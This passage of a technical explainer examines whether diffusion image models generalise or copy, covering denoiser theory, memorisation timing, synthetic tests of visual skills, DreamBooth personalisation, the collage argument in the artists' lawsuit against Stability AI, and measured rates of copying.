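$$\hat{x}^*(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\|z - \alpha x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\|z - \alpha x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}$$

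A picture gets a large weight if its shrunken version $\alpha x_i$ is close to $z$, and the weights add up to one.

The smallest interesting case has two "pictures", each a single number, −1 and +1. The formula then simplifies to

$$\hat{x}^*(z) = \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha z}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. Take $z = 0.5$. At a noisy stage, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, the picture +1 gets 72% of the weight and −1 gets 28%, so the estimate is about 0.44. Near the end, with $\alpha = 0.98$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the same $z$ gives an estimate of almost exactly 1.

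If the sampler starts from $z = 0.5$ at the noisy stage and carries the static implied by each estimate over to the next, it goes through these steps:

| $\alpha$ | $\sigma$ | $z$ | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The sampler passes through 0.44 and 0.83, which are not training pictures, and ends on a training picture. Starting from −0.5, it would end on −1. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback, because the closer the mixture gets to a training picture, the more weight that picture receives and the harder the next step pulls towards it.

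The same thing happens with billions of pictures. The best estimate is the average of the whole collection when the noise is very strong, and the nearest training picture when it is very weak. A caption only narrows the collection to pictures with matching captions.

### Smoothing the pull towards each picture

A real network might learn a blurred version of this formula, in which the pull towards each training picture is less sharp. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, studied this idea mainly for training points spaced evenly along a line. With the pull smoothed, sampling produced new points on the line between the training points. Chen also found that neural networks smooth the pull in a similar way without being explicitly made to.

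Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, use a formula that shows the effect in the two-picture case. It describes a denoiser with an adjustable amount of error, $\delta$:

$$\hat{x}_\delta(z) = \frac{\delta^2 z + \sigma^2\, \hat{x}^*(z;\tilde{\sigma})}{\tilde{\sigma}^2}, \qquad \tilde{\sigma}^2 = \sigma^2 + \delta^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is always 1, and $\hat{x}^*(z;\tilde{\sigma})$ is the best estimate at a noise level slightly higher than the real one. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $z = 0.5$, an error-free denoiser gives 1.00. With $\delta = 0.5$ the estimate is 0.56, so the sampler barely changes the mixture and can end on a number that was not in the training set.

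Whether smoothing produces a good new picture depends on what lies between the training pictures. The midpoint between a photograph of a clock and one of a dog is only a double exposure, but a sensible third photograph may lie between two photographs of a clock taken from nearly the same angle. Smoothing alone therefore explains new pictures best where the training pictures are close together, and it doesn't explain why a network would smooth in directions that lead to sensible pictures.

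### Mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli give a more specific account for convolutional networks, image networks that compute each output pixel from a limited window of the input and use the same weights at every position. The restriction to a window is called locality. Using the same weights everywhere makes the network shift-equivariant, which means that moving the input moves the output by the same amount. A network with these limits can't compute the ideal formula, because that requires comparing the whole mixture with whole training pictures.

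They worked out the best denoiser that obeys both limits. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding window with every window of the same size in every training picture, then averages the central pixels of those windows, weighted by the same exponential formula. Distant parts of the new picture can therefore move towards different training pictures.

A model with only shift-equivariance can produce only shifted copies of training pictures. Locality alone lets it combine patches from different pictures, but each patch has to stay in its original position. With both limits, any patch can appear anywhere, and Kamb and Ganguli call the resulting image a patch mosaic.

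Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and windows of three by three pixels. The ideal denoiser can produce only these two pictures, while the local one can produce any black and white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its window. A picture with a black left half and a white right half qualifies, since the window of a black pixel at the border has six black pixels and three white ones. A white picture with a single black pixel does not qualify. The number of qualifying pictures grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

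Kamb and Ganguli then gave their formula and real trained networks the same starting static and compared the final pictures pixel by pixel. They fitted only the window size to the networks, and it shrinks as the noise falls. For the best match on each of four sets of small pictures (handwritten digits, clothes, CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces), they report a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Across the individual network types, their results range from 0.89 to 0.96. This is strong evidence, because the formula involves no training and still predicts which new picture a given piece of static will produce.

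The formula also predicts some mistakes. Late in sampling, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so one side of a pair of trousers develops without information about how many legs the other side already has. The networks trained on clothes generated three-legged trousers and three-armed shirts, and the formula produced the same ones from the same static.

The theory doesn't cover attention, which Stable Diffusion and FLUX use throughout to let distant parts of a picture influence each other. On a CIFAR-10 network with attention, the formula's median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still well above the ideal denoiser's 0.48. The network often seemed to make a recognisable object out of the mosaic, for example by smoothing the background around it. The test pictures were also tiny and had no captions, so the mosaic explains only part of how a model generates a picture of a dog in a bucket.

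### New pictures first, copies later

Large networks without these limits can memorise their training pictures, but this takes time. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained networks of about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 pictures from CIFAR-10. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

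At first the loss fell equally for training pictures and unseen ones. Then the two losses separated, the loss on unseen pictures began to rise, and the model began to copy its training pictures. By the end of training, the model with the largest training set produced 1% copies, and those with smaller sets produced 100%. The run with 16,384 training pictures, when stopped as the losses separated, produced no copies and had its best quality score.

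The number of steps before copying began grew in proportion to the number of training pictures. Favero and colleagues fitted this rule on sets of up to 2,048 pictures, and its prediction of the onset for 16,384 pictures was off by 12%.

They explain the rule by dividing what the network learns into two parts. One part is common to any large sample of similar pictures, such as how fur looks or where eyes go, and the time it takes to learn doesn't depend on the size of the sample. The other part is the narrow pull towards each individual training picture. With $P$ pictures, each pull affects only $1/P$ of the training data, so training learns it $P$ times more slowly. They prove a version of this for kernel methods, which are a simplified model of network training:

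$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \gtrsim \frac{P}{\sigma^\nu}$$

$\tau_{\text{mem}}$ is the time until memorisation, $\sigma$ is a low noise level, and $\nu$ depends on the kernel.

In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two models, each on 2,048 celebrity faces, with no picture in common. Early in training, the two models drew nearly identical faces from the same static, which they could only do by learning something general about faces. Later, the faces diverged, and each model's pictures became more like its own training set.

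Fine-tuning follows the same pattern. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 8,192 captioned pictures from the web, with the same step size that Ruiz and colleagues used for DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion, $5 \times 10^{-6}$. After 8,192 steps, the generated pictures were about as varied as the collection. After 262,144 steps, the average similarity between a generated picture and its nearest training picture had doubled, and some generated pictures were recognisable replicas.

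How good a model's pictures are before it starts copying depends on how much data it was trained on. Favero and colleagues tested this on an artificial language whose rules work at several levels, somewhat like letters forming words and words forming sentences. A model needed about 4,096 strings to learn one such language fully. Trained on 16,384 strings, it produced new, valid strings before it began to copy, but trained on 256 it produced valid strings only by copying. In a deeper language that needed about 10,000 strings, a model trained on 1,024 learned the lower levels and never the upper ones. Until it started copying, its output was right in small stretches but wrong as a whole.

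### What the model learns before it copies

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that it is now largely understood why large diffusion models don't memorise their training images. The training time needed for memorisation grows in proportion to the size of the training set, and for a large set it is longer than anyone trains. They want theorists to study what a model learns before it starts to copy.

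People often use "generalisation" to cover both novelty, meaning that the pictures are not copies, and fidelity, meaning that they resemble real pictures. A model can have one without the other, since static is perfectly novel but looks nothing like a real picture, and copies have high fidelity but are not new. The timing rule explains novelty, but it does little to explain why the new pictures resemble real ones.

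Marion and Wu's own runs on CIFAR-10 support this distinction. Larger training sets delayed copying and improved fidelity. Larger networks began copying sooner but produced better pictures before that point, so the ratio of network size to data can't alone explain both effects. In some runs, fidelity to real pictures rose, fell and rose again while the loss behaved normally. Marion and Wu have no explanation for this, and they did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet.

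They also found that FID gave nearly the same values whether they compared the generated pictures with the training set or with unseen pictures, even when the model had started copying. FID can't detect memorisation here because the training and unseen pictures are so alike.

The two groups disagree about what determines when copying starts. Favero and colleagues report that it depends on the number of training steps, and that using more pictures per step makes almost no difference. Marion and Wu found that copying began sooner with more pictures per step, roughly in proportion, which suggests that it depends on how many times the model trains on each picture. The two groups used different networks and training settings, and it is still unclear which result applies to a short fine-tuning run.

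A model can also depend on its training pictures without copying them. Kaiser and Kollmann call this structural memorisation. They added the same amount of noise to training pictures and to unseen ones, had the model remove it, and compared the errors:

$$G = \frac{E_{\text{unseen}}}{E_{\text{train}}} - 1$$

$E_{\text{unseen}}$ is the average error on unseen pictures and $E_{\text{train}}$ the average error on training pictures, both at the same noise level. If the errors are 1.2 and 1.0, the gap $G$ is 0.2. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gap grew with longer training, larger networks and smaller training sets.

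It was largest at medium noise levels, where the pull towards individual training pictures makes the most difference. With very strong noise, the best estimate is close to the average of all the pictures, which is no better for a training picture than for an unseen one. With very weak noise, the picture is already visible, so the pull makes less difference.

The same bias appears when the model generates pictures. Kaiser and Kollmann compared each of the model's estimates during sampling with its 20 most similar training pictures and 20 most similar unseen ones, using the DINOv2 encoder. As training went on, the estimates became more like both sets, but they moved closer to the training set than to the unseen one. The model was improving while becoming more tied to its training data. The result doesn't contradict Marion and Wu, whose definition of novelty excludes only copies, but it suggests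 that the absence of copies is a weak test of generalisation.

Kaiser and Kollmann divided CIFAR-10 into increasingly many classes and trained a model on the class labels. As each label covered fewer pictures, the gap grew, mostly at higher noise levels. They regard text-to-image models as an extreme case, because a detailed caption may match very few training pictures.

### Beyond the training range

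Generalisation is hard to test in large text-to-image models because nobody knows exactly what their training pictures contain. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on pictures they generated with a program. Their Visual Generative Lab covers six skills: size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour.

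The experiments test three kinds of generalisation. *Interpolation* means handling values between those in the training set, such as a circle with a radius of 12.5 pixels after training on 12 and 13. *Extrapolation* means handling values beyond the training range, and *composition* means combining values that the model has seen only separately, such as a red square after training on red circles and blue squares.

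The main experiment for each of the first four skills used a transformer with about 22 million parameters, trained on 10,000 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. The model received the requested value as a number instead of a caption, and a program measured the result. A size counted as correct if the drawn circle and the requested one overlapped by at least 90%, a position if it was within two pixels, an angle if it was within 5°, and a count only if it was exact. Every model scored 100% on the values it was trained on.

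| Skill | Training range | Values tested beyond it | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | radius of 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% |
| Position | a square reaching 18 pixels from the centre | at least 4 pixels outside the square | 97.4% | 29.7% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | all other whole degrees | 100% | 68.0% |
| Count | 2 to 7 objects | 0, 1, 8 and 9 objects | – | 52.5% |

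The interpolation scores for position and rotation are weak evidence that the model can interpolate. A program that always drew the nearest training value would score 100% on both, because the training values are so close together that the nearest one is within the tolerance. The same program would score about 70% on size, so a score of 97% there is better evidence of interpolation.

The same program would score 7.1% on size extrapolation, 11.2% on rotation and 0% on position and count. The models did much better, so they had learned something about each skill that extended a little beyond the training range. Circles were correct up to a radius of 24 pixels but failed from 27, where they began to look square. These limits shifted with the training range, so a model trained on radii of 9 to 16 pixels worked from 5 to 18. When asked for a circle too far from the centre, the models drew it closer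 in, sometimes with a stray fragment.

The rotation average combines very different results. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models on identical data, changing only the random start. Four drew almost every new angle correctly. The other six scored between 32% and 63%, and three of those failed near 0°, the angle farthest from the training range. All ten were equally accurate inside the range, so their accuracy there did not predict which ones would extrapolate. Results also varied for count, where one of three models failed on every new count except 0.

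Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures, with the same training time, didn't change extrapolation by more than random variation for any skill. A network about 14 times larger did better on average on count (72.1%) and position (42.5%) but not on size (44.5%) or rotation (62.0%), and the results again varied widely between runs.

The model generalised much less well when Sethi and colleagues replaced the numbers with sentences encoded by CLIP. Accuracy on the training values for size and rotation stayed at 100%, but interpolation accuracy fell to 13.3% for size and 60.9% for rotation, and extrapolation accuracy fell to 0% and 8.4%. They ran this test only once for each skill, but it suggests that a text encoder can discard the order of the values, so that "radius 12" and "radius 13" are no closer for the model than any other two captions.

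They also tested eight pretrained text-to-image models on simple requests for red circles and arrows. None followed the requested size better than chance. FLUX.2 klein, the best overall, got 58% of counts, 89.4% of positions and 74.4% of arrow directions right. These scores measure how well the models follow instructions, not how well they generalise, because their training pictures may have included many similar examples.

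### New combinations

Combining familiar values worked much better than going beyond them, provided the model had seen enough different combinations. For four shapes and eight colours there are 32 combinations. Sethi and colleagues trained models on some of them, always with about 15,000 pictures in total, and tested the rest:

| Combinations in training | Pictures of each | Accuracy on new combinations |
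|---|---|---|
| 8 of 32 | about 1,875 | 38.4% |
| 16 of 32 | about 940 | 89.6% |
| 24 of 32 | 625 | 100% |

The model with the fewest pictures of each combination did best, and adding pictures of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. In a wider set of runs with up to eight shapes and 16 colours, accuracy was 100% whenever shapes had appeared in at least six colours on average, and around 40% when they had appeared in two. Scores varied a lot between runs when shapes had appeared in few colours.

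Most other pairs of skills behaved the same way. For position and size, accuracy on size rose from 46.3% after training on about a quarter of the combinations to 99.7% after training on three quarters. The exception was shape and count, where the model got the shape right in only 10% of cases even after training on three quarters of the combinations, mostly because it drew the objects touching each other.

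Sethi and colleagues also gave one property a value outside the training range while keeping the others familiar. An unfamiliar size left the position, shape and colour intact, but an unfamiliar position did more damage. In a model that handled four skills, it cut accuracy on shape from 100% to 32% and on size to 79.5%, though the colour was always right. Asking for an unfamiliar value of one property can therefore spoil another that the model otherwise draws perfectly.

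These experiments used small models and synthetic shapes on plain backgrounds, and Sethi and colleagues leave open how far the findings apply to natural pictures. At 128 by 128 pixels, size extrapolation was similar and rotation again varied between runs. Textured pictures lowered the score for size and raised it for rotation, though the rise was within the variation between runs. The finding about combinations is probably the most useful for larger models, since billions of captioned pictures cover an enormous number of combinations, but nobody has tested it at that scale with known training data.

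### Learning a new kind of picture from a few examples

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, and theorists have tried to work out how much this reduces the need for new examples. When a model learns from scratch, the number of examples it needs grows rapidly as the data vary in more ways, a problem called the *curse of dimensionality*. For data that vary in $d$ independent ways, a typical bound on the error shrinks with the number of examples $n$ like $n^{-2/d}$. If $d = 20$, halving the bound takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as many examples, and going from one example to four lowers it by only 13%.

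Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Diffusion Models Escape the Curse of Dimensionality*, point out that results of this kind can't explain why fine-tuning on a handful of pictures works. Their analysis assumes that each picture comes from a short list of underlying numbers, and that the original and new pictures share this underlying structure. The model learns how these numbers are distributed from the large original collection. It then only has to learn from the new pictures how to translate between the numbers and the new kind of picture, which takes far fewer examples. In experiments on real pictures, they fine-tuned only the encoder and decoder, the parts of the network that do this translation, and the model produced new pictures with the features of the new set.

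The number of examples a diffusion model needs depends more on how many ways the pictures vary than on how many pixels they have. *Diffusion Model Learns Low-Dimensional Distributions via Subspace Clustering* (2024), by Wang et al., considers data that lie in several flat, low-dimensional regions. The minimum number of examples needed to learn such data grows in proportion to the regions' number of dimensions, rather than exponentially. Wang et al. later developed the framework in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2026). Photographs of one clock vary mainly in angle, distance and light, so by this reasoning a few of them can teach a model a lot, though real photographs don't lie in flat regions.

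Shared structure can also be a limitation. In *On the Limits of Latent Reuse in Diffusion Models*, Yu and Yu (2026) study models whose latent space (the compressed form in which they handle pictures) stays fixed while the rest of the model trains on new data. They assume that the original data lie near one flat region and the new data near another, with a little random noise around each. The fixed latent space keeps only the directions that mattered for the original data.

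They prove that this leaves an error that no amount of further training can remove, however powerful the trained part of the model is. Part of the error is proportional to at least

$$d_2 - \sum_{j} \cos^2\theta_j$$

where $d_2$ is the number of dimensions of the new data and the $\theta_j$ are the angles between the new region and the frozen one. If both regions are lines at 30° to each other, this comes to $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. It is 0 if the lines coincide and 1 if they are at right angles. If the new data vary in two dimensions and the latent space has only one, it is at least 1, whatever the angle.

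The rest of the error comes from noise in the new data that lies outside the frozen space. This error matters most at low noise levels, where the model forms fine detail. Training the latent space on the original and new data together can reduce the part of the error that depends on the angles, and can remove that part if the shared space has enough dimensions to contain the new region.

Real latent spaces come from nonlinear networks trained on very varied pictures, so the size of this error in practice is unknown. But Stable Diffusion's latent encoder and decoder stay fixed during personalisation, so if they blur a small typeface in every picture, fine-tuning the denoiser can't help.

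## What personalisation does and does not show about generalisation

DreamBooth's success could support several claims about generalisation, some much stronger than others. The most limited is that a model can learn to draw a new member of a class it already covers, such as your dog. A stronger claim is that it can draw your dog in scenes where nobody has photographed it, and a still stronger one is that it can draw sides and expressions that the photographs don't show. The strongest is that it can learn a new kind of thing. All of these claims assume that the subject was missing from the model's original training pictures.

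### Was the subject really new?

Ruiz and colleagues took some of their test photographs themselves and got the rest from Unsplash, a website of free stock photographs. Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of pictures from the web, which may have included some of the Unsplash photographs, either from Unsplash itself or from other sites that reused them. The main paper describes no search of the training data for the 30 subjects. It states that the model had never seen the test cat from behind, which is certain for the four photographs used in fine-tuning but only an assumption for the original training set.

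A few photographs of the subject in the training data probably wouldn't matter much. Verma and colleagues estimated how many training pictures a model needs before it can imitate something by name, and found that the number depends on the domain. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 it was 112 for classical art styles, 198 for modern ones, 234 for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on a larger collection, it ranged from 185 to 527. Five pictures of a dog on Unsplash are far fewer than any of these, and their captions are unlikely to give the dog's name.

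Their exceptions show how hard it would be to prove that a subject was absent. Stable Diffusion could imitate the actor Thandiwe Newton although only 172 pictures seemed to show her, but the collection held another 12,177 under the spelling "Thandie Newton". A search by name can miss almost all the pictures of a person, and a dog in a stock photograph has no name to search for. Being in the collection also doesn't guarantee that the model can imitate a subject. It drew Cacee Cobb badly although she appeared in 706 pictures, only six of which showed her alone.

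Comparing DreamBooth's four photographs with these hundreds of pictures does not show that fine-tuning learns far more from each one, because DreamBooth trains on each photograph about 250 times, for a total of about 1,000 repetitions. Verma and colleagues studied only ordinary pretraining and left the threshold for fine-tuning to later work.

A mass-produced object is more likely than a pet to have appeared in the model's training data. If a shop sells a backpack, the web probably has pictures of identical backpacks, and 21 of the 30 test subjects are objects. The cleanest test would use a pet born after the model's training ended. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, so anyone who has personalised it with a dog born later has run this test informally. In May 2025, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model for LoRAs, which would be strange if it could learn only subjects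 from its training data.

### A new dog in a new place

There is good evidence that a model can learn a new member of a familiar class. In the retrieval test on individual animals, DreamBooth did much better than chance but worse than real photographs. A model that always drew a typical zebra or cow would score close to chance, so DreamBooth must have learned something specific to each animal, though not everything.

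The evidence that the model can place a subject in new scenes is also good. A dog in a bucket is a new combination of familiar things, and the small models in the previous section handled new combinations perfectly once they had trained on enough different ones. In Ruiz and colleagues' pictures, the shadows, the reflections and the points where the subject touches the ground fit the scene, so the model is doing more than pasting a cut-out dog onto a background. One subject, rendered in the style of Michelangelo, has a pose that appears in none of its photographs.

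However, a picture of a new dog can have a background copied from the training data. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues found in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* that Stable Diffusion sometimes reuses the background of a training picture. If the yard around your dog were copied this way, the DINO score wouldn't reveal it, and the CLIP-T score could still be high, because a copied yard fits the word "yard" as well as a new one does. You could search for the original picture, because the German organisation LAION published Stable Diffusion's training collection as a list of links, though many no longer work.

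### The cat's back

In their boldest example, Ruiz and colleagues train the model on four photographs of a cat from the front, then have it draw the cat from behind. They write that the model can "extrapolate knowledge from the class prior" to produce such views. The back it drew is plausible, but it may not match this cat's.

Call what the photographs show of the cat $s$, and its back $b$. The photographs settle $s$. For the back, the best that any model can do is to draw from

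$$p(b \mid s),$$

which is the range of backs found on cats whose visible parts look like $s$. Suppose that 98 out of 100 such cats have unbroken stripes down to the tail and two have a white patch. A perfect model would then draw the patch in 2% of its pictures. If your cat has the patch, 98% of the pictures are wrong, and each of them shows a perfectly good cat. A better model or longer training wouldn't help, because the information isn't in the photographs.

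"Extrapolate" is also too strong a word for this example, at least if it means going beyond the training range. The original training pictures must have included many cats seen from behind, so only the combination of that view with this cat's fur was new.

One test that doesn't need the real cat is to generate several pictures of its back and compare them. Each picture starts from different random noise, so the stripes may meet along the spine in one picture and not in the next. If fine-tuning had taught the model a particular back pattern for this cat, correct or not, the pictures would agree. To find out whether the pattern is correct, you would photograph the cat from all sides, train on the front views only, and run the retrieval test with a gallery of real cats' backs. Zebras would be a harder case, since the stripes on one flank differ from those on the other.

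The same applies to expressions. Four photographs of a person with a straight face don't show the gap in their teeth or the way one eye closes when they laugh. This may partly explain why, in Ulusan and Kiefer's study of DreamBooth portraits, strangers often accepted pictures that people who knew the subject found poor. A stranger can only compare the portrait with the photographs, while a friend also remembers expressions the photographs don't show.

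### A new kind of thing

The evidence is weakest on whether a model can learn a new kind of thing. DreamBooth depends heavily on the class noun in its captions, and the model would have no useful noun for a new kind. Ruiz and colleagues also report that dogs and cats are easier to learn than rarer subjects, and that the model sometimes can't produce as many variations of the rarer ones.

The most exotic pictures in the DreamBooth paper cross a particular Chow Chow with other species. The prompt is "a cross of a [V] dog and a" followed by the other animal's name, and the results keep distinctive features of the dog's face. The blend is impressive, but the model could already draw both kinds of animal. A transparent version of a teapot likewise combines a familiar object with a familiar material. Ruiz and colleagues add that some such changes are harder than others, depending on what the base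 model has learned.

A proper test would leave a whole class out of the original training, say every picture of a giraffe, and then personalise the model on one giraffe. This would be very expensive with a model the size of Stable Diffusion, but possible with a small one. The small models of simple shapes often failed on values outside their training range, which gives little reason to expect success. A giraffe would still be easier than a subject unlike anything in the training data, because the model would have been trained on other animals with legs, spots and long necks.

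### What fine-tuning leaves open

The best argument that personalisation shows real generalisation comes from the training loss. Its subject term covers four photographs, all with the caption "a [V] dog", and a denoiser that reproduced one of those photographs for this caption would minimise that term. The class term covers only the caption "a dog". No training example has the caption "a [V] dog in a bucket", so the loss is the same whatever the model draws for that prompt.

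Two fine-tuned models could have the same loss even if one draws your dog on its sofa for every prompt and the other draws the dog in a bucket when asked for that. Although the loss does not favour either model, a run that stops in time usually produces the second. That model generalises in the usual machine-learning sense, because it produces the right output for an input that was not in training.

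A sceptic can reply that the model's ability to put the subject in new scenes comes from its original training. The model could already draw dogs in buckets, and fine-tuning changes each weight by a few thousandths at most, so it would be surprising if that ability were lost. Longer fine-tuning supports this explanation, because the poses and backgrounds of the photographs then start to reappear in the generated images.

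That reply seems right about the fine-tuning, but the same puzzle comes up in the original training. A perfect denoiser for the billions of web pictures it was trained on would only reproduce them, so a new word attached to it would have nothing to combine with. Pretraining must have left the model able to vary the animal and the place separately. DreamBooth is useful evidence of this, because the model can still do so with an animal it had no name for.

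### What the frozen model could already draw

The opposing case is that personalisation only recombines what the model has already learned. A frozen model can get close to a subject once it has the right word, as Textual Inversion showed, although its DINO score of 0.569 is not very close. Ordinary members of the subject's class scored 0.493 in one of Ruiz and colleagues' tests and DreamBooth scored 0.668 on Stable Diffusion, so the learned word covers only about two fifths of the distance. (This is a rough comparison, because the 0.493 comes from Imagen and a smaller set of subjects.)

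Decoupled Guidance is better evidence that the frozen model could already draw these subjects, because it changed no weights and still scored slightly higher than DreamBooth on the cropped subject. The scores come from DINO, which is poor at fine markings, so this may not hold for details such as a zebra's stripes.

A model's ability to draw something doesn't show that it saw that thing in training. Stable Diffusion's decoder will return almost any photograph if given the right grid of numbers, whether or not the photograph was in its training data. This comparison somewhat understates the sceptic's case, because the grid for a 512 by 512 pixel picture has 16,384 numbers and a learned word has only 768, so the weights must supply much more of the dog than of the photograph. It seems most likely that the model can draw an enormous range of dogs, most of which appear in no training picture,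 and that the learned word selects one of them. If so, the subject is a recombination of what the model learned, and the range itself is a product of generalisation in pretraining.

The weights2weights method represents a new person as a mixture of the ways in which known people differ. The sceptic can cite this as evidence against generalisation, but a model that can vary jawline and beard separately has learned more than a stock of faces. The method's trouble with unusual faces is stronger evidence for the sceptic's view.

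The number of photographs a subject needs is weaker evidence of how the model generalises than it first appears. The Corgi needed fewer than the backpack, as you would expect if the model builds subjects from familiar parts and has more dog parts to work with. But you would expect the same of any learner that uses experience, including a person who has met many dogs.

Much of the disagreement over whether these models only recombine parts of their training images is about how large a part must be. If parts can be a few pixels wide, every image is a recombination and the term is uninformative. If parts must be whole objects, an image of a known dog in a pose it was never photographed in is not a recombination. Combining familiar things in new ways is also a kind of generalisation, so even if the sceptics are entirely right, their argument is evidence only against extrapolation.

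### The collage argument

The size of the parts also matters in a lawsuit that began in January 2023. Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, the company that released Stable Diffusion, together with Midjourney and DeviantArt, which they said had built products on it. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), their lawyers argue as follows:

1. For each training picture, a diffusion model finds the steps that rebuild it from noise, and stores them.
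2. The trained model is therefore like a folder of billions of JPEG files, with small details lost.
3. A prompt for a dog in a baseball cap eating ice cream selects stored pictures with those words in their captions, and the program blends them.
4. The result is necessarily a derivative work, and Stable Diffusion is "a 21st-century collage tool".

Butterick (2023), one of the lawyers, adds in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion* that this is true whether or not the output looks like any training picture.

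This account fits the perfect denoiser of the previous section much better than it fits Stable Diffusion. The real network has one set of weights for all its training pictures and doesn't store a list of steps for each. A prompt acts only through vectors computed from its words, so it doesn't select stored pictures. The lawyers illustrate blending with a published example in which two photographs of faces merge into one convincing face, but the researchers gave the program both photographs as input.

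The digital-rights group EFF argued that the model is too small to be a folder of JPEGs. It takes up about four gigabytes and learned from more than five billion pictures, which leaves less than one byte for each, while even a tiny picture file takes thousands. The artists later cited a remark by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Taken literally, his figures weaken that claim, because two gigabytes shared among five billion pictures is about 3.2 bits each, enough to tell roughly nine pictures apart.

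The model's size per training image is only an average. The model is too small to store copies of all its training images, but it could store a few, since fifty pictures at 100 kilobytes each would take up five megabytes, about a thousandth of the model. A personalised model may have room for all of its training photographs. A rank-16 LoRA of 24 megabytes, trained on four photographs, has six megabytes for each, which is plenty to store them whole.

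Techdirt (2023) reported that the defendants quoted the complaint's own statement that the output for a given prompt is unlikely, in general, to closely match any particular training picture. This is compatible with Butterick's legal theory, because he doesn't think resemblance is necessary. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model stores its training pictures like a folder of JPEGs.

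Still, "collage" is partly accurate, because Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaics are collages of a kind. But by the end of sampling, their patches are less than about five pixels across. A jury would probably picture much larger pieces, so it matters how often models copy anything larger than these patches.

### How often image models copy

Somepalli and colleagues counted an output as replicated if it contained an object, in the foreground or background, that appeared identically in a training picture, apart from minor changes such as a flip or a shift in colour. They took 9,000 captions from a set of 12 million pictures used to train Stable Diffusion, generated a picture from each caption, and searched the set for the closest match to each generated picture. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5, the level above which they saw a lot of copying.

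Some of these copies reproduced only part of a training picture. Prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa from the training data about 20% of the time. In another case, the background came from a training picture but the person was new. Very close matches were usually to pictures that appeared many times in the training data, 34 times on average compared with about 12 for a typical picture.

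The 1.88% could be off in either direction. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so it must have missed copies, but prompts taken from training captions may produce more copying than ordinary prompts do. Comparing whole pictures is also a poor way to find collages. If a generated picture takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another, it can't be very similar overall to both when the two photographs have nothing in common. The researchers built a piece-by-piece comparison for this problem, but used a faster single comparison for Stable Diffusion because the search was so large. The figure is therefore least reliable for collage, the kind of copying that the artists allege.

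In one study, models trained on 300 or 3,000 celebrity faces reproduced some of them exactly, while one trained on the full set produced only similar faces. The study found no significant copying in 100,000 pictures generated by a model trained on ImageNet.

EFF's estimate is far lower, at less than one in a million, but it measures something else. It appears to come from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, which Metaphysic's *Stable Diffusion and Imagen Can Reproduce Training Data Almost Perfectly* (2023) describes. The researchers generated 500 pictures for each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, 175 million in total, and identified 50 memorised ones with no false positives. They therefore recovered one distinct picture for every 3.5 million generated. This isn't the chance that a given output is a copy, because the method found memorised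 pictures by looking for captions that repeatedly gave nearly the same result. It also looked only for copies of whole pictures, so it wouldn't count an output that copied just a sofa.

The same researchers also tried to recover unusual pictures instead of duplicated ones. They recovered none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion, but three of 500 from Imagen, each of which had appeared only once in its training data. Many of DreamBooth's results come from Imagen, so if one of the Unsplash photographs was in Imagen's training set, the model could have memorised it even from a single copy, although the low recovery rate suggests this would be rare. The researchers concluded in January 2023 that the question of whether large models create new pictures or copy and interpolate between old ones "remains open".

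Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained diffusion models on artificial strings whose parts combine by known rules. The models memorised strings built from common parts first, even when every training string was unique, so removing duplicates does not fully prevent memorisation. Before the models copied whole strings, they overproduced the common parts. Similar effects appeared in models trained on pictures.

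Their measure of partial copying shows why matches alone can't settle the collage dispute. A model that had learned the rules perfectly and copied nothing would still produce some parts that happen to be in the training set. To allow for this, they calculate

$$\lambda = \frac{N_c - N_g f}{N_g(1 - f)}$$

$N_g$ is the number of valid parts the model generated, $N_c$ is how many of them are in the training set, and $f$ is the share of all valid parts that the training set contains. Suppose a model generates 1,000 valid parts, 400 of them are in the training set, and $f$ is 0.2. A model that copied nothing would generate about 200 training parts by chance, so $\lambda = (400 - 200)/(1000 - 200) = 0.25$, as if the model copied a quarter of the time and otherwise drew evenly from all valid parts.

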